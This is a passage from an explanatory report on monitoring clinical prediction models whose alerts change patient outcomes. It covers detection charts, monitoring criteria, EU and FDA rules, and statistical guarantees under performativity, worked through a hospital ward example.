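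Feng and colleagues simulated a violation that made a real change look smaller, and the chart became slower to detect it. In the worst case, clinicians began relying more on the unrecorded factor at the moment the model decayed, and the power to detect the decay fell by 30%. Feng and colleagues consider this unlikely because clinicians would have to know exactly when the model got worse. But one event could cause both changes. If an unfamiliar infection makes the model worse, doctors may well rely more on their own judgement from the day it arrives.

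### How trust delays the alarm

To study trust in the model, Feng and colleagues simulated three kinds of clinician. Some ignored the model, some treated each patient with a probability equal to their predicted risk, and some treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50% and nearly nobody below it. The effect of trust depended on which patients' risks had changed.

When risks changed most among both the lowest-risk and the highest-risk patients, clinicians' trust in the model made little difference to the detection delay and may even have shortened it. Clinicians who trusted the model left more low-risk patients untreated, and the chart could detect the change in them. When the change was largest among high-risk patients, trust lengthened the delay substantially, because clinicians treated most of the patients whose outcomes would have revealed it. On the ward, collecting 300 untreated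 alerted patients for the chart takes about six months if staff treat 150 of the 200 patients alerted each month, and 15 months if they treat 180.

Ansari and colleagues object that the chart becomes less effective as trust rises, which is also when treatment distorts measured accuracy the most. This is too broad as a summary of the simulations, but it fits alerts like the ward's, because most of their possible failures involve patients whom staff are supposed to treat. Ansari and colleagues also point out that the chart detects a change but doesn't measure its size. After an alarm, a hospital could estimate the size from the same untreated patients, but only if conditional exchangeability holds.

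If the chart is too slow, Feng and colleagues suggest warning staff against relying too heavily on the model, or randomly withholding its recommendations where this is ethical. Well-timed retraining may also reduce the need for alarms. In their simulations, the chart took longer to raise an alarm when the model kept learning from untreated patients. After a large change, the median alarm came 80 patients later. After a small change, the chart raised an alarm in fewer than half of the runs, because retraining had often restored the model's calibration first. Unlike the retraining that made the ward's alerts stop and start, this method never uses data from treated patients. It also requires separate groups of patients for retraining and monitoring.

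Feng and colleagues also tried the chart on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco. They trained a model on data up to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting after anaesthesia, and counted patients as treated if they received at least two anti-nausea drugs. Monitoring began in December 2019 with a 20% false alarm limit. The alarm came in late 2020, and the change appeared from the chart to have begun in May.

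The pandemic is a plausible cause, since it changed who had surgery and how healthy they were. But the anaesthesia department had also changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs. A change in how doctors choose whom to treat can break the chart's assumptions, so the department's change might have caused an alarm even if no patient's underlying risk had changed. The model didn't guide these patients' care, so the exercise tests the chart on real changes in a hospital but not on masking by a model's own alerts.

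### Choosing what to monitor

Hospitals could also track measures other than calibration. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) compares several monitoring designs for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days of leaving hospital. The model estimates the risk with and without a follow-up appointment, and a clinician sees the prediction before deciding whether to schedule one.

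A hospital could hold the model to one of three criteria. The first requires the model's positive and negative predictive values to stay above set levels for all patients together. The second requires the same within chosen subgroups, such as age groups. The third requires that the model never be overconfident, meaning that no subgroup's predicted risk is more extreme than its true risk by more than a small tolerance. A prediction of 80% fails this test if the true risk is 60%, but passes if the true risk is 95%.

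For each criterion, the data can be observational, with clinicians choosing freely, or interventional, with the hospital assigning follow-up at random. Random assignment may still favour the option the model recommends, provided every patient has a known chance of getting either one.

| Criterion | Ease of interpretation | Protection of subgroups | Conditions with observational data | Conditions with random assignment |
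|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values for all patients | High | None | No unrecorded reasons for treatment; some chance of either option for every patient; a study of clinicians' choices before monitoring starts | Some chance of either option for every patient |
| Predictive values in subgroups | High | Moderate | The same | The same |
| No overconfident predictions | Medium | Strong | No unrecorded reasons for treatment | None |

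The conditions differ because predictive values need the kind of weighting described earlier for frail patients. To calculate the weights, a hospital must first let clinicians use the model for a while and learn how they choose between options. The weights become unstable if clinicians almost always follow the model, which they are more likely to do if it is accurate. The overconfidence test compares each prediction with the outcome under the option the patient received, so it needs no weights and remains valid if clinicians' habits change while it runs.

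The simulations covered 12 kinds of change. Feng and colleagues also included a naive monitor that ignores the effect of treatment. It was the fastest to detect a change in the whole population's risk, but only because predictive value had already dropped when the model launched. In other cases it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that allowed for treatment, the overconfidence test was consistently the most likely to detect a change, and its advantage tended to be greater when the change was small or affected few patients.

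Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected patients who got an appointment, but slowed it when the change affected those who didn't. This is because clinicians left most patients without an appointment, so ordinary care supplied more data about them than a randomized design would. Feng and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence test with observational data is a reasonable choice for this model, though the hospital may need to recalibrate the model before the test starts.

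Their simulations assume that clinicians base their choices on recorded information about the patient, so they don't show how well the recommended design would work when nurses respond to frailty that isn't in the record. An alarm is also hard to interpret, because the model may have decayed or its predictions may have been slightly wrong for one small group all along.

The overconfidence test also detects errors in only one direction for any given prediction. With the paper's cut-off of 50%, a prediction of 40% counts as a prediction that the patient will stay well, so it is overconfident only if the true risk is higher. On the ward, the test would detect an infection that raised the risk to 50% but not one that lowered it to 25%, even though the second error is larger. If the hospital used its own alert threshold of 30% as the cut-off, the test would detect the fall but not the rise. A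 hospital worried about both missed patients and pointless alerts would need to test in both directions.

Ansari and colleagues object instead that this approach suits a model that introduces a treatment clinicians weren't already using, but not one meant to direct an existing treatment to more of the right patients. In the second case, as on the ward where staff already treated 80 patients, outcomes without treatment differ from outcomes without the model. The monitor could still detect a change in how well the model predicts untreated outcomes, but the hospital couldn't use it to decide whether the alerts improve on usual care.

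A model can also distort its own monitoring data in ways other than through treatment. Feng and colleagues note that clinicians may consult the readmission model only for difficult cases, and insurers may pay for different care depending on the predicted risk. Hospitals may also be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model had labelled high-risk, which would make the prediction self-fulfilling. None of the designs Feng and colleagues simulated was set up to deal with this self-fulfilling effect.

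### Monitoring patients instead of predictions

A hospital could count how many patients deteriorate instead of measuring the model's accuracy. Hospitals care more about this count than about any measure of prediction, and treatment doesn't mask it. The count can also reveal harm that barely affects accuracy measures, such as more patients without alerts deteriorating because nurses are busy elsewhere. But it is a poor guide to whether the model works, as the ward's numbers show.

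| Alerts | Response | Deteriorations per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| None | Usual care | 100 |
| Accurate | Staff treat 150 patients and treatment works | 70 |
| Accurate | Staff ignore the alerts | 100 |
| Accurate | Staff treat 150 patients but treatment doesn't work | 100 |
| Random | Staff treat 150 patients and treatment works | 92.5 |

The random alerts go to 200 patients, of whom 20 would deteriorate, and treatment prevents 7.5 of these events. Judged by patient outcomes, random alerts that staff act on do better than an accurate model that nobody uses. Ansari and colleagues also give low trust and the lack of an effective treatment as reasons why an accurate model may not improve outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a model's usefulness depends on whether its predictions come at the right time, fit into clinicians' work and call for resources that the hospital has.

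Outcomes can also improve for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the season or a change in clinical practice. Even without such changes, gradual decay is hard to spot. If the ward's model decayed until it flagged only 50 of the 100 patients who would deteriorate, the monthly count would rise from 70 to about 81. Chance alone moves that count by about 8, so a reliable test would need about four months of data even with a well-established baseline.

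A trial that randomly assigns whole units or hospitals to use the model would separate the model's effect from seasonal and other changes. But Balcarcel and colleagues note that planning, running and publishing a trial can take years, during which patients and practice may change enough to make the model outdated. Trials are therefore better suited to deciding whether to adopt an alert than to monitoring one.

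Tracking several measures together can help a hospital tell why more patients are deteriorating. If the log shows that staff have stopped responding to alerts, the model may be fine. If staff respond as before but untreated patients' outcomes no longer match the predictions, the model is the likelier cause. When nearly everyone with an alert is treated, the hospital has too few untreated patients for this check and may have to withhold some alerts or estimate the treatment's effect.

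### What the rules require

The EU provision closest to this problem is Article 15 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and "perform consistently" throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the level of accuracy and the accuracy measures they used in the instructions.

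Article 15 also addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and must address any such loops with appropriate mitigation measures. This plausibly covers a model that automatically retrains on outcomes its own alerts have changed. It doesn't cover a fixed model, although treatment distorts that model's measured accuracy just as much.

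Article 15 doesn't specify which outcomes developers should use to measure accuracy, or require that the system not affect them. If the ward's developer declared a positive predictive value of 40% after a silent trial, the hospital would measure 25% once staff began to treat patients, and might wrongly conclude that the model no longer performs consistently. The article tells the Commission to encourage the development of measurement methods, which could settle which outcomes to use.

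These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them, partly because the technical standards are late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because it is part of a product regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as the EU's medical device rules.

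Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit particular requirements for products covered by product-specific legislation that offers equivalent protection. A hospital alert launched in 2027 and left unchanged might therefore never have to meet Article 15.

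Under the Act, developers should also monitor their systems after release. According to Recital 155, part of the Act's introductory explanation, this is especially important for systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, the monitoring should cover how a system interacts with other AI systems, which could help with the problem, described earlier, of two models guiding care for the same patients.

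The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has asked questions about real-world monitoring, but its document that deals with the subject most directly sets no requirements. The FDA released that document, *Request For Public Comment* (2025), on 30 September 2025, as Newberger (2025) reports in *Request for Comments*, and accepted responses until 1 December. The agency stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance. Earlier draft guidance had already outlined expectations for monitoring over a device's whole life, according to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick.

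In the request, the FDA says that tests on past data can establish a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in a changing hospital. It lists changes in clinical practice, patients and data as causes of drift, and says that user behaviour and workflow may also affect performance. It uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" interchangeably, so its terms don't separate the changes that an input monitor can detect from those it can't.

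None of its questions is about how to obtain outcomes that the device hasn't influenced. The closest is about how clinical usage and user interactions affect performance over time, and a hospital could describe the problem in its answer. Another is about which methods work best for incorporating clinical outcomes into model updates. Because that question includes no warning about treated patients, it could encourage the kind of retraining that switched the ward's alerts off.

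Scientists at the FDA's device centre know about the problem and co-wrote both of the monitoring papers by Feng and colleagues. The FDA funded the first paper, but neither represents the agency's official views.

Balcarcel and colleagues argue that regulators still treat a medical product as fixed, but a predictive model keeps changing the care it is measured against. They also note that TRIPOD+AI, the reporting guideline for studies of prediction models, doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the resulting treatments might affect later performance. They want future rules to include continuous auditing and periodic recalibration. Recalibration could do harm if the rules let hospitals use outcomes that the model's own alerts had already changed.

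## What do statistical guarantees still cover when predictions change the data?

Developers often support an accuracy figure with a generalization bound, a theorem that gives an upper limit on the model's error on new cases. Standard bounds assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which stops being true once people act on the predictions. Several recent theorems replace that assumption with one about how strongly people respond to the predictions.

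### A bound for a fixed model

The simplest guarantee rests on Hoeffding's inequality, a result about averages of independent quantities. Suppose a developer fixes a model and then tests it on n independent cases. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|true error − measured error| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is √(3.689 / 20,000) = 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds for any model and any distribution of cases, as long as the developer did not use the test cases to choose the model.

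Suppose the hospital tests its model on 10,000 ward patients before staff see any alerts, and the model gets 14% of them wrong. The hospital can be 95% confident that the true error is between 12.6% and 15.4%. Once staff act on the alerts, the model gets 17% wrong. The theorem is still true, but it covers only patients who receive the same care as those in the test. Testing a million patients before staff see any alerts would shrink the margin of error to 0.14 percentage points, but the interval would still be centred on 14%.

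The hospital can repeat the test after launch and get a bound on the new error, 17% give or take 1.4 points, that is valid for as long as staff keep responding in the same way. But patients' outcomes are less certain to be independent after launch, because two patients with alerts may need the same nurse.

### Adding a term for the change

The model's error is the probability of an event, namely that prediction and outcome disagree. The total variation distance, described earlier, covers every event, so it limits how much the error can change:

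error after launch ≤ error before launch + distance between the joint distributions of inputs and outcomes

On the ward, the inputs don't change, and the whole distance comes from the outcomes of patients with alerts. They make up 20% of patients, and their event rate falls by 15 points, so the distance is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. The bound is 14% + 3% = 17%, which equals the error recorded on the ward.

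The bound is exact because every changed outcome turned a correct alert into a false alarm. In the earlier sepsis example, alerts prompted extra cultures and recorded cases rose from 80 to 110. The distance there is again 0.03 and the bound 17%, but the measured error falls to 11%.

The 0.03 is hard to find. Comparing the inputs gives a distance of zero, for the same reason that an input monitor misses the change. The hospital can't estimate the distance from data collected before launch either. Three wards could have identical records up to launch, after which staff on the first ignore the alerts, staff on the second treat 150 patients, and staff on the third order extra cultures. The distances would be 0, 0.03 and 0.03, and the errors would be 14%, 17% and 11%. After launch the hospital could estimate the distance by comparing 25% with 40%, but by then it could measure the error directly.

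The hospital can calculate a cruder limit from its log of treatments, without waiting for any outcomes. If alerts can change outcomes only for the patients whom staff treat because of them, the distance is at most their share of all patients. With 150 of 1,000 patients treated because of alerts, the error after launch is at most 14% + 15% = 29%. This limit is far too high, since only 30 of the 150 outcomes changed.

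### When the sample and the population both react

A more general theory also starts from the share of people who respond. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how well a model trained on a sample will do in the whole population when either may react to its predictions. In one example, job centres in Bavaria predict which job-seekers will stay unemployed and offer training to those at highest risk. The employment agency then wants to use the model throughout Germany.

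Predictions may affect only the sample if the agency shows them only in Bavaria. They may affect only the population if the agency trained the model on records from before any predictions. They may affect both if the agency retrains the model on Bavarian records that its predictions have already changed and then uses it nationwide.

When predictions affect only the sample, Rodemann and colleagues bound the excess risk by a sum of three terms. The excess risk is the model's average loss in the unaffected population minus the lowest average loss that any model of the same type could reach there.

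| Term | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | L × (ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂n))^(1/v) | How far the sample differed from the population before any prediction |
| Performative | L × K × G × (m/n)^(1/p) × D | How far the predictions have moved the sample |
| Complexity | (2FL/√n) × (12C + √(2 ln(1/δ))) | How easily the type of model can fit chance patterns |

Here n is the number of people in the sample, and m is the largest number whose records change in response to predictions in any one round. L is the most the loss can change per unit change in a case, and K is the most the fitted model can move per unit change in the data. D is the greatest possible distance between two cases, F is the largest possible prediction, v is the number of dimensions in the data, and C is the richness of the model class. The exponent p depends on how one measures the distance between distributions, and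 c₁ and c₂ are unspecified constants.

The retraining factor G is 0 for a model trained only on untouched data and 1 for a model retrained once on changed data. With further retraining, G depends on ε, which measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model or in the earlier data. G grows exponentially with the number of rounds if ε(1 + K) is above 1 and stays bounded if it is below 1.

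With more data, the sampling and complexity terms shrink to zero. The performative term does so only if m/n also shrinks, and there is no reason to expect that, since a larger ward with the same alerts has proportionally more patients whose outcomes change. Rodemann and colleagues call m/n the performative response rate. It is 3% on the ward, but nobody can tell which 30 patients treatment saved, so the hospital would have to use the 15% who were treated as an upper limit.

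If the population reacts too, the bound must also include the population's response rate. Rodemann and colleagues estimate this rate from the sample and add a margin for sampling error. The estimate is sound for a random sample of job-seekers but less so for a pilot region, because job centres that volunteer to test a model may follow it more closely than the rest.

The worst case occurs when predictions make themselves true in the sample but false in the population. Suppose a hospital group pilots the ward's model at a site where alerts mainly prompt extra cultures, so the measured error falls from 14% to 11%. At the group's other hospitals, alerts lead to successful treatment and the error rises to 17%. The pilot has understated the error by 6 points, twice the distance of 0.03, because the two reactions go in opposite directions. The same doubling appears in the bound as the term 2LR,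 where R limits how far the sample or the population can move. The bound has to allow for such a reversal, whether or not it is likely, because it assumes almost nothing about how people react.

Each round of retraining on changed data loosens the guarantee through G, so the original model has the tightest bound. But each round also provides more data on how many people respond. Suppose the records of 30, 24 and 36 patients out of 1,000 each month change in three successive months. The 95% upper limit on the population's response rate is 4.6% using only the highest month and 3.5% using all three. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend using the original model on new people and the later data only to estimate their reaction.

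The pooled figure is calculated as if the months were independent, which is doubtful because in their set-up the same people stay in the sample from round to round. It is also calculated as if the response rate were steady, but hospital staff may trust the alerts more over time.

### How tight the bounds are

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the theory with a 2% sample of German labour market records from 1975 to 2017. Their first calculation uses 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. Within 14 days, at least one input had changed for 1,816 of them, or 3.0%. From this they calculate that, with 95% confidence, the model's average loss in the population exceeds its loss on the training data by at most 0.30. The sampling term contributes 0.02 and the performative term 0.29.

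The margin is measured in logistic loss, which for each person is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% for everyone has a loss of 0.69, so a margin of 0.30 is wide. The true margin is probably wider. The calculation uses a square root in the sampling term where the proof has a fourth root, and the fourth root raises that term from 0.02 to 0.20. With the appendix's constants, the printed formula also gives a performative term of about 0.95 instead of 0.29.

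The inputs to the calculation are also uncertain. The calculation sets ε equal to the response rate and both unspecified constants to 1. It also counts every change in the records as a response to predictions, although people's records change within two weeks of losing a job whether or not anyone has scored them. Rodemann and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration and note that a real application would need records of past predictions, which are rarely available.

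In the second calculation, they simulate giving training to 1% to 50% of 41,585 job-seekers, starting with those at highest predicted risk, and assume that everyone trained finds work. With their constants, the performative term is 56 times the square root of the share trained.

| Share of job-seekers trained | Performative term |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.6 |
| 10% | 17.7 |
| 50% | 39.6 |

Under the calculation's limits on the inputs and the model, the loss for any one person can't exceed about 5.3. Even at 1%, the bound is higher than that, so it would hold for a model that was wrong about everybody. These theorems show which quantities a guarantee depends on, but an employment agency couldn't use the numbers to decide whether to deploy a model. Rodemann and colleagues accept loose bounds in exchange for assuming so little.

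### When the developer knows the response

A guarantee can be much tighter if the developer knows how people respond. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies models that make yes-or-no predictions. A class of models is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable if, with enough data, a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best model in the class, with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Here the learner sees only data from before deployment but must achieve low error after deployment. Learning would be impossible if the response could be anything at all.

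Kirev and colleagues assume a linear response. For a case with probability P of the outcome before deployment, the probability afterwards is

a₁ × P + a₂ if the model flags the case

a₃ × P + a₄ if it does not

The error after deployment is then

(1 − a₂) × P(flag) − a₁ × P(flag and outcome) + a₃ × P(no flag and outcome) + a₄ × P(no flag)

On the ward, treatment prevents 37.5% of the deteriorations among patients with alerts, so a₁ is 0.625. The other patients are unaffected, so a₃ is 1, and a₂ and a₄ are zero. The formula gives 0.2 − 0.625 × 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.17. All the probabilities in the formula come from pre-launch records, so a hospital that knew a₁ was 0.625 could have predicted the 17% without showing anyone an alert.

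Kirev and colleagues prove that any model class that is learnable in the ordinary setting is still learnable under a known linear response. The loss of precision can be small. Their bound has a term for the complexity of the model class, which is the same for the ward as it would be if predictions had no effect, and a term for sampling error. With 10,000 patients and 95% confidence, the sampling term is 3.6 points if predictions have no effect and 3.9 points with the ward's response.

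This qualifies a conclusion that Rodemann and colleagues draw from their bounds, that the more a model affects data, the less can be learned from them. On the ward, the loss from a known effect is 0.3 points. Most of the loss in the general theory seems to come from not knowing what the effect is.

But a single event rate isn't enough to find the constants. A fall from 40% to 25% fits a₁ = 0.625 and a₂ = 0, and it also fits a₁ = 0.25 and a₂ = 0.15. Both pairs give the same result for the current model. If a new model also flagged patients with a 10% risk, their risk would fall to 6.25% with the first pair and rise to 17.5% with the second, as it might if the treatment had dangerous side effects. To find the constants, the hospital would need the event rates with and without alerts for at least two groups at different risk, and it would need a third group to test whether the response is linear.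 Kirev and colleagues extend their analysis to constants that the developer knows only approximately.

Even a perfect guarantee of this kind can lead to a bad choice of model. A model that never raises an alert has an error rate of 10%, because 100 of every 1,000 patients on the ward deteriorate unflagged. The current model's error rate was 14% before launch, and the response to its alerts raised it to 17%. A learner that minimised the error after deployment would therefore switch the alerts off, and 30 more patients in every 1,000 would deteriorate. To avoid this, the hospital would have to count a missed deterioration as much worse than a false alarm.

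### Retraining on limited data

Perdomo and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version of the earlier convergence theorem. It requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the earlier limit, which leaves room for sampling error. If the developer collects enough new cases after each deployment, repeated retraining will, with high probability, get within a chosen distance r of the stable model and stay there.

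The number of cases required can be very large, because it grows in proportion to (1/(εr))^d, where d is the number of inputs plus one for the outcome. Halving the distance r therefore takes four times as many cases if there is one input and 2,048 times as many if there are ten. Weaker responses in outcomes don't require more data, although the formula seems to imply that they do. A distribution map that meets the definition with a small ε also meets it with any larger one, so the developer can use the largest value the theorem allows. The theorem gives the number of cases only up to an unspecified constant, so a hospital can't use it to plan a sample size.

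A developer may instead want a confidence interval around a retrained model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, prove a central limit theorem for this purpose, meaning that with many cases per round the errors in the fitted parameters approximately follow a normal distribution. The variance differs from the textbook one, because an error in this month's model changes next month's data and so carries over into the next model. For a model with one parameter,

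variance now = sampling variance of this round + g² × variance in the previous round

where g is how far the retrained model moves for each unit of change in the deployed one.

In the coin example, g is ε, and the inherited part is negligible when ε = 0.2. A coin with ε = 0.8 and μ = 0.05 responds more to the forecast and less to the input, but its stable forecast is still 75%. With 1,000 tosses in each round, a textbook 95% interval for the forecast has a margin of 2.7 points, but after many rounds the correct margin is 4.5 points. The textbook interval would then contain the right value only about 76% of the time.

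In an extended paper also titled *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) find this kind of shortfall in simulations of a population that shifts with the model, an educational programme based on a real study, and a system that chooses between language models and learns from the responses it selects. In all three, ordinary intervals covered the stable model much less often than intended, though they were accurate for their own target, the best model for the current data.

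Part of the gap can come from unfinished retraining. With the strongly responsive coin, a developer who starts with no model and fits five in succession reaches an average forecast of 66.8%, about 8 points below the stable 75%. Gao and colleagues widen their intervals for the stable model to allow for this difference.

To calculate the variance, the developer needs g, which means knowing how the data respond to small changes in the model. Li and colleagues propose deploying one slightly altered version for each parameter alongside the main model. They suggest, for example, charging slightly different prices in different local markets. This is practical for a policy with two or three parameters, but a hospital model with 30 coefficients would need 30 extra versions in every round.

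Both papers also show how to combine a small number of recorded outcomes with model predictions for many cases without recorded outcomes. The recorded outcomes correct the bias in the predictions, and the additional cases narrow the interval. This could help lenders, who wait years to learn about defaults, but the recorded outcomes must come from the deployment under study, because repayments under last year's model would reflect how borrowers responded to that model.

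### Controlling a chosen kind of error

Risk control guarantees that a given type of error stays below a chosen level. A hospital might set its alert threshold so that, with 95% confidence, the model misses no more than 20% of deteriorations. Standard methods set the threshold on past cases and assume that future cases will be similar. On the ward, the model misses 20% of deteriorations before launch and 28.6% once staff act on the alerts.

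*Performative Risk Control* (2025) adapts these methods to predictions that influence outcomes. It refines the calibration in repeated steps, with guarantees that cover the predictions throughout the process as well as at the end. The paper tests the method on predictions of credit default. Any such guarantee needs some limit on how much outcomes can change between steps, since otherwise a small adjustment could invalidate it.

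The guarantee would also apply to recorded outcomes, which may not be what the hospital wants. Measured against the outcomes patients would have had without the model, the ward was already meeting its 20% target. To bring recorded misses back to 20%, it would have to lower its threshold until it flagged about 7 of the 20 patients it now misses, probably along with many who would have stayed well.

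### Which assumptions can anyone check?

Developers can check some of the conditions in these theorems in advance, because they choose the loss function and the type of model. Rodemann and colleagues make this point in defence of their own conditions. But their results also require the data to respond smoothly to the model, and developers cannot choose how the data respond.

| Guarantee | Assumption about the response | Before deployment | After deployment |
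|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding bound | None; cases must keep the same distribution | Can't be checked | A new test measures the new error |
| Total variation bound | The size of the distance | Needs a trial | Outcomes give an estimate if nothing else has changed |
| Rodemann and colleagues | Response rate, and ε if the model is retrained | A pilot helps if other sites respond alike | A log of actions gives an upper limit |
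| Kirev and colleagues | Linear, with known constants | Needs a trial | A holdout group can estimate the constants |
| Perdomo and colleagues, finite samples | ε below γ/(2β) | Can't be checked | Deployments can disprove it but not confirm it |
| Li and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | ε below γ/β, and a smooth response | Can't be checked | Altered versions test smoothness near the current model |

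The constant ε is hard to estimate because it applies to every pair of models. Deploying two models and dividing the change in the data by the distance between the models gives only a lower limit on ε. For example, consider only the ward's high-scoring patients and a model whose single parameter is the risk it reports for them. Models that report 40% and 35% both trigger alerts and both produce an event rate of 25%, so they give an estimate of zero. Models that report 30% and 29.9% fall on either side of the alert threshold, and their event rates differ by 0.15, so they give an estimate of 0.15 / 0.001 = 150. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so the finite-sample theorem needs ε below 0.5. A hospital that had tried only the first pair would wrongly conclude that it was safe to retrain.

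The hospital could make the assumption true by replacing the fixed threshold with a chance of an alert that rises steadily from 0% at a reported risk of 10% to 100% at a reported risk of 50%. The event rate among high-scoring patients would then fall by 0.375 points for each extra point of reported risk, so ε would be 0.375. The hospital could safely retrain the model, which would settle at a stable forecast of 31.8%. However, only about 55% of these patients would get an alert, and 64 of every 200 would deteriorate, compared with 50 under the fixed threshold, which amounts to 14 more deteriorations a month.
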